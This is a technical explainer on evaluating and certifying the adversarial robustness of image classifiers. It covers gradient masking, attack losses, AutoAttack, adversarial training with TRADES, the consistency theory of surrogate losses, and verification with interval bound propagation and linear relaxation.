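Published accuracy figures sometimes reveal gradient masking. Another of the thirteen papers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an l-infinity epsilon of 0.5. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the classifier can give only one label. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%, so the attack must have failed. The code passed the outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing part of the chain and switching to the margin loss lowered accuracy at epsilon 0.031 from a reported 57% to below 20%.

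### A missing sign

A third defence from the same set tries to detect adversarial examples. It rejects an input if random noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the prediction. In the original evaluation, at epsilon 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues expect the success rates with these two losses to differ by a few points at most, so they read the code.

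Standard l-infinity PGD steps along the sign of the gradient. This code instead added the raw gradient, multiplied by a step size, to the input, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. For cross-entropy, that size is often 10⁻⁵ or less where the classifier is confident, and it can reach 1 near a tie between classes. For the margin loss, it tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. With a step size of 0.01, sign steps cover the full epsilon of 0.1 in ten steps, while raw steps along a gradient of size 10⁻⁵ would need at least a million. The low success rate with cross-entropy therefore came from the step rule and was not evidence of robustness.

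The defence's developers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had meant to leave the sign out. The same code also ran inside the detector, which used the number of steps to measure distance to the decision boundary. The number of steps is a poor measure of that distance when the sign is left out, and Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the sign.

### Logits on the wrong scale

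Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training gives more weight in the loss to training images that PGD can push across the decision boundary in fewer steps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD on cross-entropy at epsilon 0.031. They multiplied the logits by 10 when computing the attack's gradient, without changing the classifier's predictions.

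| Training method | PGD, 20 steps (as first reported) | Same attack, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The reweighted network is seven points ahead in the first column, but about three points behind when the lower figure in each row is used. Hitaj and colleagues also tried scaling the logits by factors from 0.01 to 100. The attack was strongest against ordinary adversarial training when the logits were unchanged, and against the reweighted network when the factor was 10.

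They attribute the improvement to a stronger gradient. But their attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so, as with MIFPE, a change in the gradient's direction is at least as likely an explanation. Suppose a network's logits lie close together, with the true class 0.1 above one rival and 0.5 above each of eight others. Cross-entropy then puts only 16% of its upward push on the closest rival. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises that share to 87%.

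Adding more steps did not reveal the problem. Even 200 very small steps barely lowered the accuracy, because every step used the same poorly scaled loss.

### A success condition that no longer fits

Some recent defences give the network 2K outputs for a K-class problem, pairing each real class y with a dummy class y + K. Training encourages the network to assign adversarial examples to the dummy class paired with their true class, and the classifier converts any dummy prediction back to the real class before returning it.

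The usual test for an adversarial example is that the true class's margin is negative. Suppose the true class has a logit of 2, its partner has 5 and no other output exceeds 1. The margin is 2 − 5 = −3, which looks like an error, but the classifier converts the partner back and answers correctly. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, give the right condition:

max(z_y, z_(y+K)) − max z_i < 0, with the second maximum over all i other than y and y + K

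In the example the left-hand side is 5 − 1 = 4, so the attack has failed. The expression is the ordinary margin of a K-class classifier whose logit for each class is the larger of that class's pair.

Using the wrong condition can distort a robustness figure in either direction. An evaluator who counts dummy predictions as errors will report too little robustness. An attack that heads for the dummy partner, or stops on reaching it, will miss real errors and suggest too much. Yu, Feng and colleagues found overestimates. Their own attack adds two MIFPE losses, one for the true class and one for its partner, and puts more weight on whichever currently has the larger logit. These are their results for one such network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

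| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps | 62.71% |
| Margin loss, 100 steps | 73.03% |
| MIFPE, 100 steps | 65.14% |
| AutoAttack | 58.61% |
| DAWA, 100 steps | 32.01% |
| DAWA with targets, 1,000 steps | 29.52% |

The margin loss did worst, probably because the highest-scoring rival class was usually the harmless partner. On two other dummy-class networks, accuracy fell from 50.18% under AutoAttack to 39.83% under the stronger attack, and from 57.18% to 31.32%. The stronger attack's designers made these measurements and reported them in a preprint. An attack cannot certify robustness, although they write that AutoAttack "certifies" the 58.61%.

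### The AutoAttack ensemble

AutoAttack is the standard first test of a new defence. Croce and Hein built it in 2020 from four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- FAB, which uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the true class and a target, and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. It also has 100 steps for each of nine targets.
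- Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that improve its loss. It sees only the network's output scores and may query the network 5,000 times.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail on it. For 48 of 49 networks without random components, accuracy under the ensemble was lower than the defence's paper had reported, and for 13 of them it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

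AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, because gradient masking can make all three of its gradient-based attacks fail on the same network. On a k-Winners-Take-All network with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB found no adversarial examples. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it is usually the weakest.

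Croce and Hein call the ensemble a minimal test. All four attacks are designed to cause an ordinary misclassification, without accounting for dummy classes or a detector that may reject the resulting input. 5,000 random queries may also be too few when the gradients are useless.

### Searching for the attack automatically

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) wrote a program that chooses an attack to suit the defence. It first looks for layers it can remove, or replace with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Then it builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each for its success on the images where the previous ones failed. To choose each attack, it tries 64 combinations of algorithm, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. The losses include cross-entropy,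 the margin loss, DLR and the negated score of the true class, in targeted and untargeted forms.

On 10 of 24 defences, the search lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points compared with AutoAttack. The largest drop, from 77.64% to 26.87%, was on a detector-based defence. The accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All network fell from 64.91% to 17.70% under a different gradient-free attack, which estimates a gradient from the scores at many nearby points. That attack took 38 hours, compared with less than three for AutoAttack.

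On five of the best adversarially trained networks, the search changed the result by less than 0.1 points. One of these was a geometry-aware reweighted network, apparently the version trained with extra data, which kept 59.56%. So the weakness Hitaj and colleagues found may be limited to the version trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

For the first attack in each sequence, the search selected the margin loss for nine defences, the score of the true or target class alone for six, DLR for five and cross-entropy for only two. For the other two defences it selected FAB, which has no choice of loss. When Yao and colleagues removed the choice of loss from the search, its score fell by about 3% on average over one group of defences.

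A search can only combine the parts it has. On the detector with the missing sign, it reached 3.07%, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand reached zero. A person must also define success for the search, so the usual condition would give wrong results on dummy classes too.

### An ordered check

These checks assume a standard image classifier, full access to the network and an attack that has left accuracy higher than expected.

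1. **Compare cross-entropy with a scale-invariant loss**, such as DLR or MIFPE, using the same steps and starting points. A difference of a few points is normal. If the scale-invariant loss is far stronger, look at the size of the gradients and check that the code takes the sign. If it is clearly weaker, its leading rival may be a class that does no harm, as with dummy classes.

2. **Rescale the logits inside the attack**, using factors from 0.01 to 100. If accuracy is lowest at some factor other than 1, the original loss was badly scaled, and the lowest figure is the one to report. The drop may be only part of the problem. On a defence with one logit near 0 and the rest near −200, Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a constant and accuracy went from 24% to 18%. A loss built on the distances that the classifier actually compares took it below 0.5%.

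3. **Raise the steps and restarts, and vary the step size**, until accuracy stops falling. For an ensemble with a reported accuracy of 48%, Tramèr and colleagues got 26% by tripling the step size, 10% with 250 steps instead of 10, and 7% with three restarts. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary, then brought it to zero. If accuracy is still falling, the earlier figure came from an unfinished search. If it is flat, the search has converged, but possibly on the wrong loss, as with the reweighted network.

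4. **Try targeted versions**, with every wrong class as a target if there are only ten. A large drop means that the untargeted loss was pursuing the wrong rival. On the defence with the unstable logarithms, nine targets with five restarts each, counting a success at any step, took accuracy from just under 20% to below 5%.

5. **Run a gradient-free attack.** With full access to the network, a gradient attack should normally do better. If the gradient-free attack gives a lower accuracy, suspect masking. If it finds nothing, that is weak evidence, particularly for a classifier with random components, which makes the scores noisy.

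6. **Confirm that a higher loss does mean misclassification.** Judge errors by the defence's final answer, after any rejection or relabelling, and look for correct outputs with a higher loss than known errors. If there are any, even a perfect search could fail. One defence had a separate detector for each class and predicted the class with the highest score. Its authors' attack raised the highest wrong score, which can happen without any change in the prediction if the true class's score rises as well. Tramèr and colleagues raised each target's lead over the other scores instead, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

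A loss that fails the sixth check can still find real errors. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence in which three networks vote. They knowingly used a loss on the averaged probabilities, which do not always agree with the majority vote, and still cut accuracy to 1.5%. The check matters when an attack fails. It needs little computing, so it makes sense to do it first for any defence with unusual outputs. Otherwise, the other five checks may be done with the wrong definition of an error.

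## Training against attacks and what the loss guarantees

Adversarial training trains a network on the same kinds of attacks used to test it. An attack changes each training image, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. A low training loss shows that the network withstands that attack. Whether the loss also guarantees robustness depends on how close the attack came to the worst case.

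### The min-max problem

Write L(θ, x', y) for the cross-entropy of a network with parameters θ at a point x' with true class y. Madry and colleagues' objective is

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x', y), with the maximum over all x' in the perturbation ball around x

Adversarial training approximates the min-max problem by alternating between maximizing the loss over perturbations and minimizing it over the parameters. For each batch, it holds the parameters fixed and runs PGD on every image. It then holds the perturbed images fixed and takes one gradient step on the parameters to lower the cross-entropy on those images. With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

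Danskin's theorem justifies holding each adversarial point fixed when computing the parameter gradient, provided the attack finds the worst point. If the loss is smooth and has a single worst point, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters equals the gradient of the loss at that fixed point, even though the worst point moves when the parameters change. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for PGD, which may stop at a different point.

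In the running example, suppose the only trainable parameter is b, the constant 0.4 in logit A. The worst-case margin is 1 − b, or 0.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to b at margin m is 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is 0.354 at the worst point and 0.168 at the original input. One step of adversarial training therefore lowers b about twice as far as one step of ordinary training, and lowering b raises the margin at every point in the ball.

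### The ln 2 bound

The earlier bound on the error rate has a worst-case version. A ball that contains even one misclassified point has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2, so

robust error ≤ average worst-case loss / ln 2

where the robust error is the share of inputs with at least one misclassified point in the ball. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves the two-class version for any continuous loss that never rises as the margin grows and that tends to zero. The divisor is then the loss at a margin of zero. The bound holds for every classifier, however someone trained it.

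The bound can be very loose. For the network described earlier with a worst-case margin of 0.1 on every input, the bound on robust error is 93%, although the true error is zero. For the network that fails on 30% of inputs, the bound is closer, at 33%. Once the average loss reaches ln 2, the bound is at least 100% and gives no information.

The loss at a point found by an attack gives no such bound on the robust error. In the earlier one-coordinate example, the margin attack moves to x = 1 and misses the error at x = −1. At x = 1 the true class leads the other two classes by 0.2 and 2.5, so the cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(−0.2) + exp(−2.5)) = 0.642. Dividing by ln 2 gives 93%, but the robust error on a dataset made of copies of this input is 100%. The gap can be far larger with masked gradients, because the attack may stay at a point where the loss is almost zero.

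Training can also create this gap, because any change that makes the attack fail lowers the loss. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes an extreme case in networks trained against the single-step FGSM attack. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD could fall to nearly zero within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM kept rising. The networks had learned to resist FGSM's single step but not PGD's multi-step attack.

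### TRADES

Every input on which a classifier isn't robust is either wrong to begin with or right but close to a point with a different prediction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) built a training loss on this observation in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but for which its prediction changes somewhere in the ball around the input.

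The natural error and the boundary error each need a surrogate. For the natural error, this is cross-entropy at the original input. For the boundary error, take two classes and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. The prediction changes somewhere in the ball if f(x) × f(x') is zero or negative for some x' in the ball, and this condition doesn't involve the label. A decreasing surrogate φ of the product, scaled so that φ(0) is at least 1, is an upper bound on the boundary error. Dividing the product by a positive constant λ doesn't change its sign, so the bound holds for every λ, and the user has to choose how to balance the two terms.

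For several classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are equal. With p(x) for the network's class probabilities at x, the TRADES loss is

−ln p_y(x) + β × max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x')), with the maximum over all x' in the ball

The weight β corresponds to 1/λ. The attack inside the loss maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The attack must start from a slightly shifted copy of x, because the divergence has its minimum at x and its gradient there is zero.

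In the running example, the true class's probability is 0.832 at (1, 1) and 0.646 at the worst point, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.0856. The TRADES loss is 0.184 + 6 × 0.0856 = 0.698 with β = 6 and 0.270 with β = 1. A larger β trains the network more strongly to give the same prediction throughout the ball, even if it becomes less accurate on unmodified inputs.

The ln 2 bound doesn't hold for the TRADES loss because of its divergence term. Suppose there are two classes and the true class has probability 0.51 at the input and 0.49 at the worst point in the ball. The divergence is only 0.0008, so the loss with β = 6 is 0.678, which is below ln 2 even though the input isn't robust. For two classes, a valid bound has to divide the loss by 0.62 when β = 6 and by 0.41 when β = 1, instead of by ln 2. It also requires the true maximum of the divergence, which PGD may not find.

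These results are for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity epsilon of 0.031 for the original TRADES networks and 8/255 (0.0314) for the later ones.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 (2019) | 88.64% | PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 (2019) | 84.92% | PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| TRADES, β = 6, tested later | 84.92% | AutoAttack | 53.08% |
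| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 93.25% | AutoAttack | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | AutoAttack | 73.71% |

Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 7.5 points. Little of the later improvement came from changing the loss. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues still used TRADES but trained a much larger network on tens of millions of synthetic images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues scaled up the network and the data further in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

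### Separate objectives for the attacker and the learner

In Madry and colleagues' formulation, the attacker maximises the same cross-entropy that the learner minimises, so the game is zero-sum. Robey and colleagues argue that it shouldn't be, because lowering an upper bound on the error helps the learner, but an attacker can raise that bound without causing any error, as with points P and Q earlier. Their attacker therefore minimises the margin, and the learner minimises cross-entropy at the point the attacker returns.

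In practice, the attack targets each wrong class in turn and keeps the point with the smallest margin, so it runs nine times per image on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

Robey and colleagues go further and say that the usual formulation voids all guarantees of robustness. For a perfect attacker, this is too strong. Let x_m be the point of the ball with the smallest margin. If the ball contains an error, x_m is one, so the loss there is at least ln 2. The largest loss in the ball can't be smaller than the loss at x_m. Hence

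robust error ≤ average L(x_m) / ln 2 ≤ average worst-case loss / ln 2

Both formulations give a valid bound only if the attacker is perfect, in which case the non-zero-sum bound is at least as tight. With two classes they're identical, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin.

Danskin's theorem no longer applies under the new formulation, because the attacker and the learner don't share an objective. The cross-entropy usually isn't at its maximum at x_m, so when a change in the parameters moves x_m, that movement also changes the loss. A gradient step that treats x_m as fixed ignores this effect and may not reduce the learner's objective, even if the attack is perfect.

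The case for the non-zero-sum method therefore rests mainly on experiments. Robey and colleagues used it to train networks on CIFAR-10 that were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. Their networks also avoided robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images falls late in training while the training loss keeps improving. Networks trained with ordinary PGD overfit this way after the first cut in the learning rate. When used only as an attack, the method matched and sometimes beat the strongest existing attacks. The overfitting result is the most useful, but the comparison changes both the attack loss and the number of attacks per image, so it can't show which change prevents the overfitting.

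### Calibration and consistency

The ln 2 bound is useful when the worst-case loss is small, but sometimes no classifier can make that loss small because some inputs could belong to either class. The question is then whether minimizing the loss also minimizes the robust error.

A loss is consistent if, for every distribution of data, whenever the average loss of a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest value any classifier can reach, their error rate also approaches its own lowest value. This is weaker than Le and colleagues' requirement that a loss rank all classifiers correctly, because it only concerns classifiers that are close to optimal.

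Calibration applies the consistency requirement to one input at a time. A loss is calibrated if, for any input and any probability that its label is +1 rather than −1, a nearly minimal expected loss at that input always means a nearly minimal expected error there. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) explains that this simpler property is worth checking because it is always necessary for consistency. In ordinary classification, with no restriction on the classifier, it is also sufficient for the usual continuous losses. With an adversary it may not be sufficient, because the perturbation balls around neighbouring inputs overlap, so the best prediction at one input depends on the inputs around it.

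The theory mostly covers binary classification, where the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of a single score f(x). The loss is φ(y × f(x)), and cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, φ(t) = ln(1 + exp(−t)). In ordinary classification, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. The logistic loss is consistent because its slope there is −1/2.

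Adversarial training tries to minimise the worst-case value of a loss over the ball. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) proves that this worst-case loss isn't calibrated if the original loss is convex and never rises with the margin. The result assumes that the classifier family contains the zero function and, for every input, one function that is positive throughout the ball and one that is negative throughout it. Networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs meet these conditions.

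An input whose two labels are equally likely shows why. For a convex loss, the average of φ(t) and φ(−t) is never below φ(0), so a score of zero throughout the ball is optimal. Now suppose the score is 0.01 at one point in the ball and −0.01 everywhere else. The worst-case logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(0.01)) = 0.698 for either label, barely above the minimum of 0.693. But the adversary can cause a mistake whichever label occurs, so the classifier's error is 100%, compared with 50% for a constant prediction. Shrinking 0.01 towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, but the error stays at 100%.

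Meunier and colleagues object that the earlier proofs by Awasthi and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. Under that rule, convex losses fail even without an adversary, because the optimal score at an evenly split input is zero. The objection is fair, but the conclusion still holds. No score is zero in the example above, and Meunier and colleagues themselves prove that no convex loss is calibrated when a score of zero counts as a prediction of one class.

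*A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) shows that convex losses are still not calibrated under a less strict definition, for linear classifiers as well as for networks. This definition lets the tolerance depend on the input and the label probabilities, instead of requiring one tolerance to work for all of them.

### Linear classifiers and the claim about continuous losses

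Awasthi and colleagues also state that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions about the data. They prove this only for linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1. They construct a distribution with more label noise in some directions than in others, which moves the minimiser of any continuous loss away from the most robust classifier. Later work shows that the result doesn't extend to all classifiers.

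Their simulations use points on the unit circle, with noisy labels in one quarter of it. The best linear classifier has a weight vector at 45 degrees and a robust error of 50.0%. Minimising the hinge, ramp or logistic loss gives a vector at about 8 degrees and a robust error of about 52.6%. The direction is off by about 37 degrees, but the error is only about 2.6 percentage points higher.

In another simulation, the classes lie on two separate line segments, and one linear classifier has no robust errors. Minimizing the logistic loss gives a classifier with a robust error of 7.6%. Since the weights can't grow, the scores stay between −1 and 1 and the loss can't approach zero, so the ln 2 bound doesn't help. A ramp loss calibrated for this family does no better, at 7.8%, which confirms that calibration isn't enough. Minimizing a steeper ramp loss, which the best classifier can bring to zero,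 gives a classifier with no robust errors.

### Losses that are consistent

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, settle the question for the case where any classifier is allowed. A loss that is continuous, never rises with the margin and tends to zero is consistent for the robust error if and only if

the lowest value of (φ(t) + φ(−t)) / 2, over all t, is below φ(0)

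The left-hand side is the best achievable loss at an input with evenly split labels. If it is below φ(0), scores near zero give a loss above this best value, so the trick with scores of ±0.01 no longer works. Meunier and colleagues had found essentially this condition for calibration and had conjectured that a family of losses they designed was consistent. Two of the five losses in the table satisfy the condition.

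| Loss φ(t) | φ(0) | Lowest average of φ(t) and φ(−t) | Consistent with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ln(1 + exp(−t)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − t) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(t)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(t − 1)) | 0.731 | 0.5 (in the limit) | Yes |
| ρ-margin, min(1, max(0, 1 − t/ρ)) | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The ρ-margin loss is a ramp that falls from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of ρ. If the average worst-case loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, for example, the robust error is within one percentage point of its own minimum, for every distribution.

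Real classifiers come from a restricted family, such as networks of a given shape. An H-consistency bound limits the excess robust error of every classifier in a family H by a function of its excess loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves such bounds for the worst-case ρ-margin loss, for linear classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer. It also proves that no useful bound exists for worst-case convex losses or the worst-case sigmoid, under mild conditions on the family. The positive result for linear classifiers doesn't contradict the one by Awasthi and colleagues, because H-consistency bounds include an extra term, which accounts for the fact that one classifier in the family can't be optimal at every input separately. This term can stay above zero however long training continues, so a bound can hold without consistency.

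### Data on which convex losses still work

A consistent loss must succeed on every distribution, and the distributions on which convex losses fail are unusual. In Frank and Niles-Weed's counterexample, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, and the adversary can move any point in the ball to any other.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) identifies the distributions for which the worst-case version of a convex loss is consistent. If the inputs have a probability density and the loss is consistent in ordinary classification, the worst-case loss is consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is essentially unique, meaning that any two optimal classifiers differ only on a region where the choice of label doesn't affect the robust error. For two Gaussian classes on a line with equal variances, the worst-case loss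 is consistent exactly when epsilon is less than half the distance between the means. If the Gaussians have the same mean but different variances, it is consistent for every epsilon. There is also a distribution for which it is not consistent for any epsilon above zero, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique.

Frank's later paper bounds the excess robust error in terms of the excess worst-case loss. If some classifier has zero robust error, the bound is the excess loss divided by φ(0), or 1.44 times the excess loss for the logistic loss. Label noise makes this factor larger. If the two classes occupy intervals at least 2 × epsilon apart but a quarter of the labels in each are wrong, the factor for the logistic loss is about 20, so coming within 0.01 of the lowest loss guarantees a robust error within 20 percentage points of the best. The factor grows without limit as the labels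 approach an even split.

### What this means for deep networks

Adversarial training with cross-entropy can work even though convex losses are inconsistent. If the classes are more than 2 × epsilon apart and the labels are correct, some classifier has zero robust error, and a sequence of classifiers that drives the worst-case loss to zero also drives the robust error to zero. These conditions plausibly hold for clear photographs and an epsilon of 8/255, since people can still name the object after any change that small. The inconsistency is more of a concern where labels are ambiguous or epsilon is large enough for the balls around examples of different classes to overlap.

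A consistent loss can still be hard to train with. The ρ-margin loss is constant wherever the margin is negative, so misclassified points contribute no gradient, and early in training most points are misclassified. The shifted sigmoid has a milder version of this problem. The logistic loss has a slope close to −1 on badly misclassified points, which is a large part of why people use it.

The theorems also assume two classes, the exact worst case over each ball, and classifiers whose average loss over the whole distribution approaches the lowest possible value. In practice, training a deep network involves limited data, an attack that approximates the worst case, and an optimiser that may stop well above the minimum. Any of these could cause a high robust error, and the theory gives no way to tell how much the choice of loss contributed. The proofs also don't cover the multi-class TRADES loss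 or the non-zero-sum method.

The ln 2 bound needs none of these assumptions and applies to any trained network, but it requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Attacks can't provide this upper bound, and verifiers prove very little about networks trained only against attacks.

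## Computing a certified margin and reading its sign

The upper bound that attacks cannot provide comes from a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. To prove a classifier correct throughout a perturbation ball, the verifier computes a number l_k for each wrong class k, such that

z_y(x') − z_k(x') ≥ l_k for every x' in the ball

With ten classes there are nine of these bounds, and the smallest is the certified margin. If it is positive, the true class has the highest logit everywhere in the ball, so no attack can find an adversarial example there.

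The worst-case margin is the smallest logit difference over all points in the ball and all wrong classes. The two minimisations can be done in either order, so handling the wrong classes one at a time adds no error. If each l_k is the exact minimum for its class, the smallest l_k is the worst-case margin.

### What each result proves

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Every bound is positive | Robust |
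| An incomplete verifier gives a bound of zero or less | Unknown |
| The exact worst-case margin is negative | Not robust |
| The exact worst-case margin is zero | Not robust, because a tie counts as an error |
| An attack finds an adversarial example | Not robust |

An incomplete verifier gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case margin, but the true value may be higher. A bound of −0.4 is compatible with a true value of −0.4 or 0.6, so it doesn't determine the sign of the margin. A complete verifier will find the sign if it has enough time.

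A single adversarial example proves that the network is not robust in the ball around an input, and anyone can check the example by running the network once. If a verifier certifies an input and an attack finds an adversarial example in the same ball, one of the programs has a bug or rounding has affected a result.

Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call a robust input that a verifier fails to certify a false negative. False positives can't occur in exact arithmetic, because a positive lower bound means the true minimum is positive too. (They use the opposite sign convention from the one here, so they certify an input when an upper bound is negative.) Their formal definitions also count a tie as non-robust. Counting a tie as an error is the cautious choice, because the usual function for picking the largest logit returns the first of any tied classes, so whether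 a tied point is classified correctly depends on how the classes are numbered.

### The true class and the predicted class

A positive bound proves correctness only if y is the true class. Suppose the true label for (1, 1) in the running example is B. The network predicts A throughout the ball, so a bound computed with y = A can be positive, but it would then prove that the network is wrong at every point in the ball. The logit difference for y = B is −1.6 at the original input, so no valid bound for B can be positive.

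Bounds against the predicted class certify stability, meaning that the prediction doesn't change anywhere in the ball, even if it is wrong. Maleki and Adibi define y as the class with the highest score at the input and then call it the true class, which is right only when the prediction is correct. If a verifier proves that 600 of 1,000 test predictions are stable, but 40 of those 600 are wrong, certified accuracy is 56%, not 60%. De Palma measures the differences from the true label, so positive bounds need no separate check that the prediction is correct.

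Stability is still useful after deployment, when nobody knows the true label. A verifier can show that no perturbation within epsilon would have changed the model's prediction, but not that the prediction was correct.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gets these bounds with the least computation, about as much as two ordinary passes through the network. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. If the intervals entering a linear layer with weights W and constants b have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outgoing intervals have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For a ReLU, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

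For the running example, where x1 and x2 each lie between 0.5 and 1.5, IBP gives:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1 | 3 |
| x1 − x2 | −1 | 1 |
| h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1 | 3 |
| h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 | 1 |
| A − B = h1 − h2 − 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.6 |

The certified margin is −0.4, so the result is unknown, even though the worst-case margin is 0.6. The network would reach −0.4 only if h1 and h2 were both 1 at the same input, but h1 is 1 only at (0.5, 0.5) and h2 is 1 only at (1.5, 0.5). IBP does not account for the fact that both hidden units depend on the same x1 and x2. In a deep network, such dependencies are ignored at every layer, and the intervals can become far too wide.

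### Linear relaxation

CROWN and related methods keep track of these connections by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. The difficulty is the ReLU, which isn't linear when its input u can have either sign. If u ranges from −a to b, with a and b positive, then

s × u ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ b × (u + a) / (a + b)

for any slope s from 0 to 1. The upper line is the chord joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

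The method starts from the margin and works backwards to the inputs:

1. The margin is h1 − h2 − 0.4.
2. The input to h1 is always at least 1, so h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly.
3. The input to h2 ranges from −1 to 1. Because h2 has a minus sign in the margin, a lower bound on the margin needs an upper bound on h2, which is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2.
4. Substituting both gives margin ≥ 0.5 × x1 + 1.5 × x2 − 0.9.
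5. The right-hand side is smallest at (0.5, 0.5), where it is 0.1.

The certified margin is 0.1, so the network is provably correct throughout the ball. The remaining gap of 0.5 comes from the chord, which allows h2 to be 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), where its true value is 0.

The last step takes the minimum of a linear function over an l-infinity ball. This minimum is the function's value at the centre minus epsilon times the sum of the absolute coefficients, here 1.1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. Over an l2 ball, the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector replaces the sum. A linear classifier has no ReLUs to approximate, so the formula gives its exact worst case, a classic result that Raghunathan and colleagues take as their starting point.

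In a deeper network, the verifier also has to find the range of each ReLU's input before it can draw the chord, and an unnecessarily wide range gives a looser chord. Every slope s between 0 and 1 is valid, so a verifier can adjust the slopes to raise the bound and stop at any time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, improving the ranges of the intermediate neurons along with the final bound.

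Adjusting slopes can't help in the running example, because the calculation uses only the upper bound on h2, and the chord is already the tightest linear upper bound. Any straight line that is on or above the ReLU at −1 and 1 is also on or above the chord between those points.

### Bounding the difference directly

A verifier could instead bound each logit separately and subtract the highest possible B from the lowest possible A. With the linear relaxation, A is at least 0.6 and B is at most 1, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.4. This is no better than IBP and worse than the 0.1 from bounding A − B as a single expression. Subtracting separate bounds combines the lowest A, which occurs at (0.5, 0.5), with the highest B, which occurs at (1.5, 0.5), even though no single input produces both.

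IBP also benefits from subtracting the logits before bounding them when a hidden unit feeds both. Adding h1 to both logits of the example network gives A = 2 × h1 − 0.4 and B = h1 + h2, and leaves the margin unchanged at every input. But A is now at least 1.6 and B at most 4, so bounding them separately gives a lower bound of −2.4 on the margin. If the verifier first writes the difference as h1 − h2 − 0.4, one copy of h1 cancels and IBP gives −0.4 again.

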